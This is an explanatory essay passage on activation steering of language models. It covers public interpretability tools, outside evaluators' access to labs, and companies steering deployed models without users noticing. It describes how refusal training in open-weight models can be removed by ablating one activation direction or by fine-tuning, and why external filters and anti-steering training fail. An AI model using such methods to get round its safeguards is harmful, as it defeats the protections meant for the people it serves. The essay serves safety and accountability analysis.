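People outside large laboratories can steer open-weight models. Making a contrastive vector can take minutes on one graphics processor, and several groups have published tools that would be expensive to build. These include the Gemma Scope autoencoders and the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for popular open models. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved method for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, with public code and an online demonstration on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Researchers need these tools to check companies' claims, but the tools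 also make it easier for others to find directions to steer with.

Some outsiders get access to closed models by agreement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including Goodfire, that would examine its models from inside the company. Depending on the task, they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems. Goodfire will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

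Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but argued that it fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as an employee. He thought Goodfire's part in particular looked like contract work. Anthropic has similar plans, and wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators would get access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

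### Safeguards that rest on training alone

Steering adds little to what an ordinary attacker can do to a closed model, because the attacker can't access its activations. The model's trained rules have to withstand the text an attacker sends, and the company can add filters and monitors that users don't control. The danger from steering comes from the company, if it deploys a steering vector without repeating its safety tests, and from anyone who gains control of its servers or steals the weights.

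Trained rules in an open-weight model work more like default settings. They affect everyone who runs the model as published, which is valuable because most users don't want to change it, but they can't reliably stop someone determined to get round them. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction from the models' internal activations was enough to stop many open models from refusing, and fine-tuning can have the same result. External filters don't solve the problem either, because whoever runs the model also decides whether to run the filter.

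Training a model to resist steering is unlikely to reliably stop people from steering copies they run themselves. Attempts so far have given partial or unreliable protection, and someone running their own copy can try many directions and strengths until something works. A hosted service can limit the number of attempts or suspend an account, but a developer can't do either for a copy on someone else's computer.

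Steering can only draw on what a model has learned, so a developer who wants to release weights safely has to consider what the model can do as well as what it will do. One possible approach is to keep dangerous knowledge separate from the start. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced a study of pretraining that confines such knowledge to particular modules, which can then be switched on or off. A developer could publish the weights without those modules. Steering could not then recover the dangerous knowledge if the separation were complete, but it might recover any that had leaked into the rest of the model.

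### A company's power to change a model unseen

The same difference in access lets a company, but not its users, steer a closed model without changing its name, weights or published instructions. The company could do this for everyone or for a single group of customers, and turn it off within moments. Goodfire's example of the angry customer was meant to be generous, but a business could use the same kind of control to offer smaller discounts to people who seemed unlikely to complain.

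Companies can already do much of this with hidden system prompts, fine-tuning or a different model behind the same name. The main difference is that steering is harder to discover. People can sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its hidden prompt, but a steering vector contains no text to repeat. Asking the model whether something has changed is also unlikely to help. Claude Opus 4.1 usually failed to detect an injected concept, even when Lindsey warned it that one might be injected.

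An outsider could still compare a model's answers over time or between accounts. This might reveal a change, but it would not show whether steering, a new prompt or an updated model caused it. Slight steering on one subject could go unnoticed if nobody asked the model about that subject.

Evaluators with access to the software that runs the public service could check directly whether it uses steering. OpenAI's first assessments will concentrate on models during training and internal use, so they may not cover the public service. Evaluators would also need to know whether the model they tested had the same steering as the one customers use. Even if the weights were identical, a steering vector added after testing could make the test results out of date.
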